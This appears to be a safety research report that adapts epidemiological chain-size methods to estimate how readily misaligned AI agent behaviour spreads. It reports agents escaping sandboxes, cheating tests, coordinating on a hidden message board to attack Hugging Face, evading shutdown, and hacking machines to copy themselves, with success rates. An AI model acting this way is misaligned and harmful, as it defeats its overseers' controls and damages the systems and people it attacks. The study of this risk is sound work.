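# Estimating how close contained AI escape attempts are to self-sustaining spread, using methods from spillover epidemiology

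## Background: diseases that keep crossing over without taking off, and the comparison with AI incidents

Some diseases pass repeatedly from animals to people, spread to a handful of further people each time, and die out. In stuttering-chain analysis, epidemiologists use the sizes of these short outbreaks to estimate how close a disease is to sustaining itself among people without new infections from animals. Since July 2026, AI developers and outside investigators have disclosed a series of incidents with a similar outline. AI agents escaped their test environments, or drew other agents into activity that their instructions forbade, and the episodes ended, as far as anyone has reported. Treating these incidents as short outbreaks would let researchers use the same arithmetic to investigate how close such behaviour is to sustaining itself.

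### Cases, chains and the threshold

Spillover is the passage of an infection from an animal population into people. Here is a small outbreak that begins with one such event:

```
animal --> A --+-- B ----- E
               +-- C
               +-- D
```

Suppose person A catches a virus from an animal and infects B, C and D. B then infects E, and nobody else falls ill. Each infected person is a case. A is an introduction, a case with no earlier human case behind it, and each of the four infections between people is a transmission. An introduction and all the cases that descend from it form a chain, so the chain size here is five. A chain that dies out by itself, as this one did, is a stuttering chain. Many are smaller, and a person who catches the virus from an animal and infects nobody is a complete chain of size one.

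The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that one case causes. In the tree, A caused three cases, B caused one and the others caused none, but R is an average over many cases in a particular population, with a particular level of vaccination and particular control measures. If these conditions change, R can change even if the virus doesn't. In the model in *Epidemic reproduction numbers in spatial networks* (Hiraoka, 2026), a disease of fixed transmissibility has a smaller R at the start of an outbreak when people meet only those nearby than when everybody mixes freely.

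When R is below one, which epidemiologists call the subcritical regime, every chain of transmission eventually ends, though it can last many rounds if R is close to one. Suppose animals infect 100 people and R is 0.5. Those 100 cause about 50 new cases, the 50 cause about 25, and so on, for a total of about 200. For any R below one, an introduction leads on average to 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), cases in all. The chance that a chain is still alive after n rounds of transmission is at most Rⁿ. With R at 0.5, that limit is below one in a thousand after ten rounds. With R at 0.9, it is still 35% after ten rounds and takes about fifty to fall to half a percent.

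When R is above one, in the supercritical regime, each round is on average larger than the last, and some chains take off, meaning they keep growing, while others die out. (When R is exactly one, chains still die out unless every case infects precisely one other, but their average size is infinite.) Suppose each case of a disease infects two people with probability 0.6 and nobody with probability 0.4, so that R is 1.2. Let q be the extinction probability, the chance that a chain started by one introduction dies out by itself. The chain dies out if the first case infects nobody, or if it infects two people and both of their lines die out, so q = 0.4 + 0.6q². The relevant solution is q = 2/3, so on average two introductions in three die out even though the disease can cause an epidemic. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* makes the general point that finite outbreaks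 can occur whether R is above or below one.

R is an average, so it also doesn't show how unevenly people transmit. If ten cases cause five new ones, R is 0.5 whether five people infected one person each or one person infected all five. The dispersion parameter, k, measures this unevenness. When k is small, a few cases cause most of the transmission. Most chains then stop at the first case and a few grow surprisingly large, so a single big outbreak is weaker evidence that the disease has changed than it seems.

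### One total, two very different diseases

Suppose two regions each record 100 cases in a year. In the first, animals infect 90 people and R is 0.1, so about 10 further cases follow. In the second, animals infect 10 people and R is 0.9, so about 90 further cases follow. An official who sees only the totals cannot tell the regions apart.

If R in the first region trebled to 0.3, the same 90 introductions would produce about 129 cases, which is unwelcome but manageable. In the second region, a rise of only 0.15 would push R past one. Keeping people away from the animals would prevent most of the first region's cases, while the main concern in the second region is contact between people. Chain sizes distinguish the two regions, averaging 1.1 cases in the first and 10 in the second.

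*Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) cites reports of a 20-fold rise in human monkeypox, now officially called mpox, since smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s. Either the virus was spreading more readily between people, perhaps on its way to becoming an established human disease, or animals were infecting more people than before. Case totals could not distinguish between these explanations because they do not show how many cases came from animals. Detailed surveillance in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo had recorded individual chains of transmission between 1980 and 1984, which gave later researchers a baseline.

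The same approach works for diseases that a country has eliminated. After measles is eliminated, travellers keep bringing it back, but the resulting chains stay short as long as enough people are vaccinated. Longer chains suggest that vaccine coverage is slipping. Health officials are also interested in animal infections that have begun to pass between people, such as Nipah virus and some strains of avian influenza. In all these cases, they want to know how close the disease is to sustaining itself and whether it is getting closer. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* uses chain sizes to examine whether transmission of the respiratory virus MERS really fell in the second half of 2013, and whether measles transmits differently in the United States and Canada.

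One reason to use chain sizes is that they are easier to collect than full contact tracing data. Contact tracing establishes who infected whom, and it needs trained teams on the spot during the outbreak. Investigators can often work out a chain's size afterwards from case histories or blood tests. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith prove that, under their model of transmission, the best estimate of R from chain sizes alone is identical to the one from complete contact tracing. Earlier analyses had already used chain sizes to estimate R, but most had assumed a value for k. The 2013 paper added a way to estimate k from the same data.

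### The AI side

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that pursues a goal by repeatedly planning, acting and reading the results, with little human direction. A session is one run of an agent, with its own task and its own running record of what it has read and done. Thousands of sessions can run at once on the same model, and they can behave quite differently because their records differ. Developers usually test agents in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, which is meant to limit the machines, networks and other agents that a session can reach. A misaligned action is one that goes against what the developer or user intended or allowed, such as tampering with a test's scoring or breaking into somebody else's computer.

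The best-documented incident is OpenAI's of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) lists models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among those that left controlled environments, though it is a machine-written entry in a public incident monitor and should be used with care. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that in September volunteer researchers were still finding new websites where rogue agents had gathered, in addition to the abandoned German wiki where thousands of agents had traded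 answers to a timed test.

AI incidents have happened repeatedly, some with many participants and some apparently with one. Together they resemble a list of stuttering chains, if the epidemiological terms apply to AI.

| Term | In disease | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A person with the infection | One agent session that takes part in the forbidden activity under study |
| Introduction | A person catches the infection from an animal | A session begins the activity on its own, without influence from an earlier case |
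| Transmission | One person infects another | An existing case causes a new one by influencing, recruiting or launching another agent |
| Common-source cluster | Several people fall ill after handling the same animal | Several sessions misbehave because of one outside cause, such as the same misconfigured test, with no transmission between them |
| Contained incident | An outbreak ends, by itself or because of control measures | An incident ends, by itself or because people or safeguards stop it |
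| Ascertainment | The share of cases or chains that health services detect and record | The share of cases or chains that developers or outsiders detect and record |

The division between introduction and transmission most needs evidence, and controlled experiments now provide some. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by using a cheat that their instructions prohibited. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agent that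 seldom starts a behaviour may therefore readily adopt it from others, and testing agents one at a time would miss most of the risk.

None of these results gives a value of R, and they varied a great deal with the conditions. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in Vaid's experiments. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that agents pass to one another, and found that a brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to them. They judge the risk real but currently limited. An R for AI agents therefore has to be reported with the model, the task, the channels between sessions and the safeguards in force, much as an R for measles has to be reported with a vaccination rate.

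The comparison is imperfect. A zoonotic virus has a reservoir outside the human population, whereas an AI introduction arises inside the agent population, from a model's own tendencies and the situation a developer has put it in. Giving a thousand sessions the same impossible task can produce many introductions at once, which may look just like contagion from outside. People also switch agents off, so a contained incident may have been dying out already or still growing when they intervened. Only an incident that was already dying out is a stuttering chain in the strict sense.

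### Two questions, and what published work offers so far

The first question is whether we can use the patchy record of incidents to distinguish an R of 0.2 from an R of 0.9, or either from an R above one. The second is how a new incident should change an estimate of risk. If an agent leaves its sandbox and influences nobody, the estimated rate of introductions should rise. The estimate of R should also fall slightly, provided that the agent had the opportunity to influence others and nobody stopped it first. A headline count of incidents omits this evidence about R because it goes up by one whether or not the agent influenced others.

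Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes people's readiness to report, how widely AI is used, and how often each use causes harm. They borrow from epidemiology to separate these factors. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared what a public incident database implied about driverless cars with the reports that California requires from operators, and found that the two agreed at close to the level expected by chance. Both groups aim to track trends in harm, but estimating R also requires knowing which cases descended from which.

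*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) defines a reproduction number for agent sessions but leaves its value for later experiments to measure. *EVOMAL* (2026) defines another reproduction number, with extinction when it is below one. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) derives the condition under which a population of misaligned agents grows, but describes this as a toy theory that makes no precise predictions about real populations. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closest to a measurement, with an early R of 1.3 to 2.1 and values of k, but its data come from simulated outbreaks that the researchers seeded themselves.

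Outbreaks of that kind show what can happen after an introduction under the chosen conditions, but not how often introductions occur in practice or what R is under the safeguards developers actually use. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an estimate of R from the record of real incidents. Any estimate made from that record today only illustrates the method, and it depends heavily on judgments about which agents influenced which.

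## Decide what counts as a case, an introduction and a transmission

Suppose an agent finds a forbidden shortcut during a test and writes it into a folder that other sessions can read. Six of those sessions use it. One of the six then asks two agents elsewhere to help it attack a company's server, and both do. No agent starts a copy of itself on another machine. If the activity under study is the shortcut, the incident is a chain of seven cases. If it is the attack, the chain has three cases, and if it is self-copying, there is no chain.

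The estimate of R depends on what an analyst counts as a case and as one case causing another, so the analyst has to define both before calculating it. Epidemiologists rarely face this problem, because infection with a particular pathogen, such as measles, defines a case. Among AI agents, "spread" can mean at least three things.

| Definition | One generation | A case ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour passing | A session reads what a case wrote, in a message or a shared file, and does the same forbidden thing | The session stops or goes back to permitted work, and no other session can read what it left behind |
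| Recruitment | A case gets an agent that is already running to join a forbidden activity, and the recruit takes part | The agent leaves the activity, or people or safeguards stop it |
| Copying | A case starts a new copy on another machine, and the copy can try to do the same | The copy stops running for good |

Under behaviour passing, a case can outlast its session. If a session closes on Monday and another agent follows a note it left on Thursday, the Monday session is still the source, much as a contaminated door handle can infect someone after the patient has gone home. Ending the case on Monday would mean recording the second agent as a new introduction, which would make the estimate of R too low and the estimated rate of introductions too high.

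In the Hugging Face incident, many agents used the message board without joining the attack, so counting the board's users would overstate the number of recruits. Even some of the attackers may have joined without anyone's influence.

A server that an agent has broken into counts as a case only if a copy of the agent runs there, however serious the break-in. Copies that the operator allowed don't count. An agent that tries to make a forbidden copy and fails counts as a case with no transmissions, because if the list included only agents that succeeded, every introduction would have at least one descendant.

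Under all three definitions, a lone agent that leaves its sandbox is at most an introduction. Transmission occurs only if another agent takes up the activity because of it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes tests in which a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the environments connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Unless one test session influenced another, the sessions form a common-source cluster of introductions and provide no evidence of spread.

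### Contacts, active life and the chance of joining

Wu and colleagues have the most complete model so far of how behaviour passes between agents. Their unit is the agent session, which matches this report's definition of a case. A session is susceptible while its running record is clean and exposed once it has received unsafe material from another session. It becomes infected when it passes on or carries out the unsafe plan. It recovers if it corrects itself, or if people isolate or reset it. The AI model's weights stay the same throughout, and a recovered session has no lasting immunity.

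Introductions occur through what Wu and colleagues call accidental mutation, in which a session with a clean record deviates on its own. If each decision independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, then 10,000 decisions give a 63% chance of at least one introduction. In practice many sessions share a prompt or a model version, so their deviations tend to cluster.

The introduction rate doesn't appear in the formula for R. With one type of agent, the formula is

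R = (λ/γ) × q_prop

where λ is the rate at which an infected session passes material to other sessions, γ is the rate at which infected sessions recover or get stopped, and q_prop is the chance that an exposed session joins in. Since 1/γ is the average active life of a case, λ/γ is the number of contacts a case makes before it ends. A case that reaches two sessions an hour for three hours, with a 10% chance of winning over each, has an R of 0.6. If monitors stop it after an hour and a half, R falls to 0.3. If it runs for five hours, R reaches one.

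γ includes both self-correction and outside intervention, so a developer who wants to know what would happen without its monitors needs a separate estimate of each.

The formula also assumes that each contact has the same independent probability, q_prop, of leading an agent to join. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) instead found S-shaped adoption curves, the kind that arise when it takes several contacts to persuade an agent.

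### Several types of agent

Agents differ in how many others they reach and how easily they join in. Wu and colleagues account for these differences with a next-generation matrix, K, a standard tool in epidemiology. Each entry is the average number of new cases of one type that a single case of another type causes, calculated as the number of contacts times the chance that a contact joins.

In a hypothetical system, coordinators hand out work and workers do it. During its active life, an infected coordinator reaches ten workers, 30% of which join, and one other coordinator, which joins with probability 10%. An infected worker reaches two other workers and one coordinator, each of which joins with probability 10%.

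| | Caused by one coordinator case | Caused by one worker case |
|---|---|---|
| New coordinator cases | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New worker cases | 3.0 | 0.2 |

A coordinator case causes 3.1 new cases on average and a worker case causes 0.3, but R for a system with several types is the largest eigenvalue of K (its spectral radius). Over many generations the mix of coordinators and workers stabilizes, and each generation is then R times the size of the one before. Here R is the larger root of x² − 0.3x − 0.28 = 0, which is 0.7, so the system is below the threshold of 1.

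The expected chain size is 1ᵀ(I − K)⁻¹v. In this formula v records the type of the introduction, I is the identity matrix, (I − K)⁻¹ adds up all the generations (I + K + K² + …), and 1ᵀ sums over the types. It is the matrix version of 1/(1 − R). For the table above,

(I − K)⁻¹ = (1/0.42) × [0.8, 0.1; 3.0, 0.9]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. A chain that starts with a coordinator has (0.8 + 3.0)/0.42, or about 9.0 cases on average. One that starts with a worker has (0.1 + 0.9)/0.42, or about 2.4. An analyst who ignored types and put R = 0.7 into 1/(1 − R) would expect 3.3 in both situations.

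In incident reports, a chain that begins with a coordinator looks like takeoff because it more than triples in its first round, but chains in this system always die out. The system's safety depends on an easily overlooked entry, the number of new coordinator cases that each worker case causes. If workers became better at influencing coordinators and this number rose from 0.1 to 0.24, R would rise from 0.7 to exactly one, although a worker case would still directly cause fewer than half a new case.

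*Contagion Networks* (2026) applies similar mathematics to preferences that three agents pick up from one another when they evaluate work. Its pairwise coefficients average only 0.14 to 0.30, but the spectral radius with all three agents connected is 1.39, above the threshold for a cascade. A three-agent matrix with only those six coefficients could not have a spectral radius above about 0.6, so something else must account for the rest, perhaps stronger influence when all three interact, or each agent's influence on its own later preferences. If self-influence is the explanation, the 1.39 isn't an R in the sense used here, because a session that keeps misbehaving is still one case. The pairwise effects were also statistically indistinguishable from those in a control run with coin-flip evaluators, though with so few pairs the test could easily have missed a difference.

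### An experiment on one link

Wu and colleagues built RogueHandoff-20 to test how readily agents take over an unsafe plan. Its 20 scenarios cover work such as incident response, refunds and medical communication. Each agent faced every scenario in three forms: a normal task, a direct malicious request, and a record of work in progress that ended just before a harmful action, with only the instruction to continue. A modified model with weakened refusals had written these records in advance. The researchers counted harm only when a protected log showed that the agent under test had itself carried out the prohibited action.

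Four model routes (models reached through particular providers) accepted the records in their original format. They caused harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and in 40–95% of tasks after the researchers inserted the unsafe history. The harm rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher with the inserted history than with a direct malicious request for the same action.

The evidence that inserted history leads to harm more often than direct requests is strong for some routes and weak for others. With DeepSeek's model, harm rose from 40% with direct requests to 85% with the inserted history. Nine scenarios led to harm only with the inserted history, and none led to harm only with the direct request. Qwen's model already obeyed 90% of the direct requests, and harm rose by five points with the inserted history. Chance would produce a rise like this, since two scenarios led to harm only with the inserted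 history and one only with the direct request.

The 40–95% that Wu and colleagues report is close to q_prop, for one exposure under one set of conditions. They warn against treating it as R, and they measured neither λ nor γ. If 40% of exposed sessions join, R is 0.04 when each case exposes an average of 0.1 sessions and 4 when it exposes an average of 10. They also didn't test whether an agent that had adopted the plan would pass it on, which is necessary for a second generation of cases.

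Even as a value of q_prop, the figure has limits. It leaves out sessions that would pass on the plan without acting on it, and it comes from synthetic, complete histories. When Wu and colleagues cut the histories short, DeepSeek's model caused no harm, and one of the GLM models caused harm in 5–20% of runs, compared with 40% for the full history. All six of those harmful runs came from histories that still contained a fully formed action. The chance of joining therefore depends heavily on what a contact carries, and an average over real messages could be much lower than 40%. The normal tasks also leave the introduction rate uncertain, because zero harmful runs in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

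Wu and colleagues surveyed only which contacts are possible. They examined 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found, for instance, that one tool's default settings let two supposedly separate containers exchange files, while another tool's separate networks blocked the attempt. λ would measure how often agents actually use such paths.

### Tests of self-copying

Early research on self-copying tested the component tasks. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks, covers obtaining resources, taking a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), installing them elsewhere and staying in place. The five models it tested succeeded on many components but posed no credible threat at the time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate, but passing all of them doesn't prove that it can. In *SOCK*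 (2025), eight models completed 26 of 40 model–task pairs in a controlled command-line setting.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) gave each system ten attempts at the whole task, and one system succeeded in 70% of attempts when it had direct access to the target machine. An October 2026 review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, judged that this study and RepliBench gave conflicting evidence and that neither showed sustained replication past realistic obstacles.

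Later experiments also required agents to break into the target. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents which machine to attack, and that machine had one easy weakness and no defences. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered queries. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, success rates ranged from 0% for GPT-5 to 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 and the small open model Qwen3.6-27B both at 33%. The researchers used a separate, stricter test for whether a copy went on to attack the next machine.

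These are success rates per attempt, so R also depends on how many attempts a copy makes before it stops running. At 33%, three attempts are enough to reach the threshold. Each successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so time is not much of an obstacle. Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck is finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but they didn't test this.

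An estimate of R for real agents should count refusals as failures, because an agent that refuses to copy itself causes no new case. The larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs in which it cooperated (19%), but in 7% of all 124 runs. In the third round of copying, 6 of 421 runs succeeded, just over 1%. However, the refusal rate in these tests depended partly on how the researchers worded the request.

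Claude Opus 4.6 reached its 81% by installing Qwen3.5-122B, because it can't copy its own weights, which Anthropic keeps private. Every generation after the first would therefore consist of Qwen copies. If every case gets one attempt and Qwen's rate stays at 19%, an Opus case causes an average of 0.81 Qwen cases, a Qwen case causes 0.19, and neither causes any Opus cases. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these averages is R, and it equals 0.19. Opus's higher rate makes the first generation of copies larger, but whether the chain can sustain itself depends on Qwen's rate. A chain that starts with Opus has an average of 1 + 0.81/(1 − 0.19), or 2.0 cases, whereas treating 0.81 as R would give 5.3.

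Some tests followed several generations. Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on one machine, and it copied itself through three more on three continents in under three hours, before they stopped the experiment. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-driven worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It spread to an average of 20.4 machines per run and reached up to seven generations. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall.

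R for that worm can't be estimated from its final tree alone. Every case except the first has exactly one parent, so dividing new cases by all cases gives a figure below one for any completed tree. Here it gives 0.95, from 20.4 new cases and a total of 21.4 including the starting agent. The early generations would give a better estimate, because the worm's growth later slowed as it ran short of easy targets. Only a few of the machines could run the model, and the others had to send their queries to those, so the two kinds belong in separate rows of K.

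*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a study at Anthropic of self-replication using cheap household devices. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests, while models of up to 30 billion parameters managed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman treat this result as an upper bound because the devices required no password on the relevant connection.

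The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude团队又搞事*, adds that the fifth trial reached seven devices and that the model installed on them had 8 billion parameters. That size is well within the range where Zhou and Freeman found models still making mistakes, so the same caution applies as with Opus and Qwen. Zhou and Freeman also expect that a real replicator might take days to double. R could still be well above one, because it is the number of new cases per case, regardless of how long each generation takes.

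In all these tests, researchers told the agents to spread. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, instead gave agents the job of keeping an online service running on a cluster of machines, with the tools to start more copies of it. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both started new copies in all ten trials. Of the two, only Qwen-2.5-72B started more than the job needed, and it did so every time. If every new copy counts as a transmission, Qwen-2.5-72B averaged 6.6 per trial and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 2. If only unnecessary copies count, Claude Sonnet 4's figure falls to zero.

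*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar set-up in which an automatic process kept shutting the service down. Across 21 model configurations, the share of trials in which agents started a new instance ranged from 0 to 100%, and the share in which they moved to a separate deployment, out of reach of the shutdowns, ranged from 0 to 70%. A Mistral model started a new instance in every trial but never moved to a separate deployment. Neither study distinguished copies from copies of copies, so neither gives an R under any definition.

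### A rule for choosing

The choice should start from the outcome that worries the person asking. A developer concerned that forbidden shortcuts will contaminate its tests should count behaviour passing. Someone worried about coordinated attacks should count recruitment, and someone worried about agents that nobody can switch off should count copying. The analyst should then check that a new case can do to another agent what its source did to it. If it can't, the chain ends there, and if it can but less well, it belongs to a different type and needs its own row and column in K. The analyst must write down all these definitions, including when a case ends and what evidence will count as influence, before anyone reads the incident reports.

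For the incidents disclosed since July 2026, behaviour passing is probably the most usable definition of transmission, because it only requires evidence that one session read another's output and acted on it. Recruitment can go in a separate column. The evidence on copying still comes mainly from experiments, and Air and colleagues note that UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

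Mixing the definitions can bias the estimate of R in either direction. If ten agents each leave a sandbox because of the same misconfiguration, counting them as ten introductions gives ten chains of size one, which suggests an R near zero. An analyst who instead records them as one chain of ten and solves 1/(1 − R) = 10 gets an R of 0.9.

The opposite error is to include incidents in which the relevant kind of transmission was impossible. Five copying chains with an average of two cases each give an estimated R of 0.5. Adding 45 escapes by agents that had no other machine within reach lowers the average chain size to 1.1 and the estimate to 0.09, even though the agents' ability to copy themselves has not changed.

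A rate measured under one definition can't be used to fill in a missing value in an estimate based on another. If an agent's posts reach ten other agents on a message board, and agents succeed in 33% of attempts to copy themselves, multiplying the two gives 3.3. That number doesn't describe any real process, because the agents reading the board are not machines that a copy could be installed on.

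## Turn incident reports into a list of chains

Outbreak investigators usually begin with a line list, which has one row for each sick person and records when they fell ill and whom they had been near. They then decide which rows belong to the same chain. Most published accounts of AI agents have no such list. They describe "incidents", and an incident can be one session, a thousand sessions, or several unrelated sessions that attacked the same company.

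Even the incidents can be hard to count. In July 2026 two companies investigated the same attack for days without realising it. The software blogger Willison gives the sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it. On 19 July OpenAI found that agents had attacked one of its own internal services. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials and learned that both were dealing with the same incident. A list compiled from both companies' notes on 19 July would have counted it as two incidents.

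Actions are another misleading unit. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 actions against real people and organisations during a British government test, which the researchers there tied to "a few connected behaviors". Ten sessions carried out the 19 actions, and some of those sessions influenced others, so the same event could be listed as 19 entries, ten or one. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's early accounts of their incidents without merging them or estimating how often such incidents happen. Estimating R requires a merged list, and therefore rules for deciding which entries belong together.

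### The Hugging Face attack

The fullest account comes from METR. Two of its investigators and a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test that requires each agent to break into a target program through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they all installed software through the same internal service, Artifactory, where they could see traces of one another. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found other agents.

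By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, a few agents were leaving messages for one another in one part of Artifactory. Roughly five hours later another agent, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, set up a second message board elsewhere in the service without knowing about the first. Within three hours of the second board's first message, 53 agents had posted there, and within six hours 76 had posted. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it. The first board never had nearly as much traffic.

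Some of the growth came from new launches rather than the board's appeal. OpenAI launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of those agents joined soon after they started. New cases per hour would rise on those days even if each case influenced no more agents than before.

The attack grew out of one of the board's projects for cheating on the test. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 asked whether anyone had access to Hugging Face, where it had seen a dataset that might help. Another agent found working credentials on 10 July and, early the next morning, a way to get further in. Within hours, the share of board users taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR based the figure of over 90% on 533 agents, leaving out any that had joined the board less than four hours before the attack started. METR estimates that there were about 700 attackers in total, so some 170 to 220 presumably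 arrived later.

Seven hundred is only 58% of the 1,200 agents that ever used the board. The two percentages differ at least partly because agents that had already stopped could not join. An estimate of the chance that an exposed agent joins should therefore use the agents that were running at the time, as METR did with the 533.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and all eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them, because agents from two batches with different start times stopped together and none had mentioned a shared deadline. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

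The attack was probably slowing by then. Nearly every agent on the board had already joined, and the attackers had found little that helped them with the test. But nobody can say whether it would have died out if the agents had kept running, especially if OpenAI had launched more of them. Statisticians call an observation like this censored. The chain had about 700 cases when it stopped, but it could have grown larger if left to run.

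The board outlasted the attack. METR found that a later set of agents rediscovered it after 13 July and adopted a method of signing messages that the first users had invented. The incident should therefore have two rows in the list, one for use of the board, which was still going on, and one for the attack. The attack was part of the board's use, so adding the cases in the two rows would count about 700 agents twice.

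Both case counts are approximate. The figure of 700 comes from an AI classifier that read the transcripts, and METR caught its analysis agents making mistakes on other parts of the work.

### Copying, or the same idea twice

If forty people fall ill after a wedding, they may have infected one another or eaten the same contaminated food. The timing of cases often shows which, because food poisoning comes in one burst and an infection passed between guests comes in waves. Timing is less helpful with AI agents, because a session can read a message and act on it within minutes, and a thousand sessions launched together may all run into the same impossible task at about the same time.

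Transcripts are better evidence because they show what an agent had read before it acted. METR describes a harmless example from the board. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, a second agent did the same. Its reasoning shows that it thought it was introducing a new convention, and METR believes that it was a separate invention. The earliest clear copying came some eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another's new mailbox and made its own. The transcripts therefore show at least two introductions, the first with no known imitators, whereas an investigator with only the dates would have recorded one.

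An agent's beliefs about its own influence are much less reliable. PHASEONE10841 concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time as it had, but they had found its board. The evidence should be what each agent read and in what order.

By that standard, the evidence of transmission in the Hugging Face attack is strong. The agents had read on the board about the credentials and the way in, and hundreds changed what they were doing after those posts appeared. What counts as recruitment is still debatable. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They classified 97 as seeking information about how the test was scored or access to the scorer, and only 25 as following a direct assignment from another agent or a division of labour. If recruitment requires a request, perhaps a quarter of the attackers were recruits. It seems more sensible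 to count the others too, because earlier cases had created the opportunity they took.

Use of the board is harder to classify. Every agent that joined had seen other agents' messages, but many were already searching Artifactory for a way to cheat. Some might have started their own boards if they had found none, as at least two agents did on 8 July. The impossible tasks and the shared service were a common source that affected thousands of sessions.

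*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) shows that a common source may be as small as one line of configuration. The experiment placed 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. When the line listed a shared message board, the agents began to coordinate on it. In the matched control, the board was still running, but the line listed a read-only service instead. In a version with a rule against messaging other workers, 39 of 50 agents that lacked a key posted anyway. Because the configuration line led each agent to the board independently, an agent's arrival there is not evidence of transmission, though what it did after reading the messages might be.

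A developer could separate the two by giving each agent its own empty board and counting how many post on it. If 10% post on an empty board and 60% post on a busy one, about five in six of the agents that post on the busy board do so because of other agents. Vaid's comparison of agents working alone with agents that had seen a teammate cheat uses this design. METR's data don't allow this comparison for the real incident because they include only agents that used the board. Making it would require searching the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched for ones that faced the same impossible tasks and never saw a message.

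Until somebody does that, an analyst can use the definition of behaviour passing and count a session as an introduction if it had read nothing from an earlier case before it acted. Sessions with incomplete records go in a third group, and the analyst should estimate R twice, counting that group once as introductions and once as cases passed on from earlier ones.

An agent on a shared board may have read messages from fifty others, and it is often impossible to tell which one caused it to join. This affects any estimate of how unevenly agents transmit, but not the size of the chain. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator, which suggests that a few agents had a very large influence.

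### Seven runs that made one another's mistake

Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The incidents involved seven runs, each with a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt by any agent to coordinate with another. One outside partner had built all the tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

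Three of the incidents were single runs, one each by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The fourth consisted of four runs by Claude Opus 4.7, all of which attacked the same company. The four agents had received the same exercise, whose fictional target shared its name with a real company, and they took the real company to be part of the exercise. This incident is therefore a common-source cluster of four introductions with no transmission, though without the transcripts it would look like a coordinated campaign.

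One could go further and treat all seven runs as one cluster, since they share a partner and a type of misconfiguration. The number of transmissions is zero either way, but the choice affects the estimated rate of introductions. Seven independent escapes would suggest that another is fairly likely whatever the developer does about this partner, whereas escapes caused by one kind of mistake might largely stop once it is fixed.

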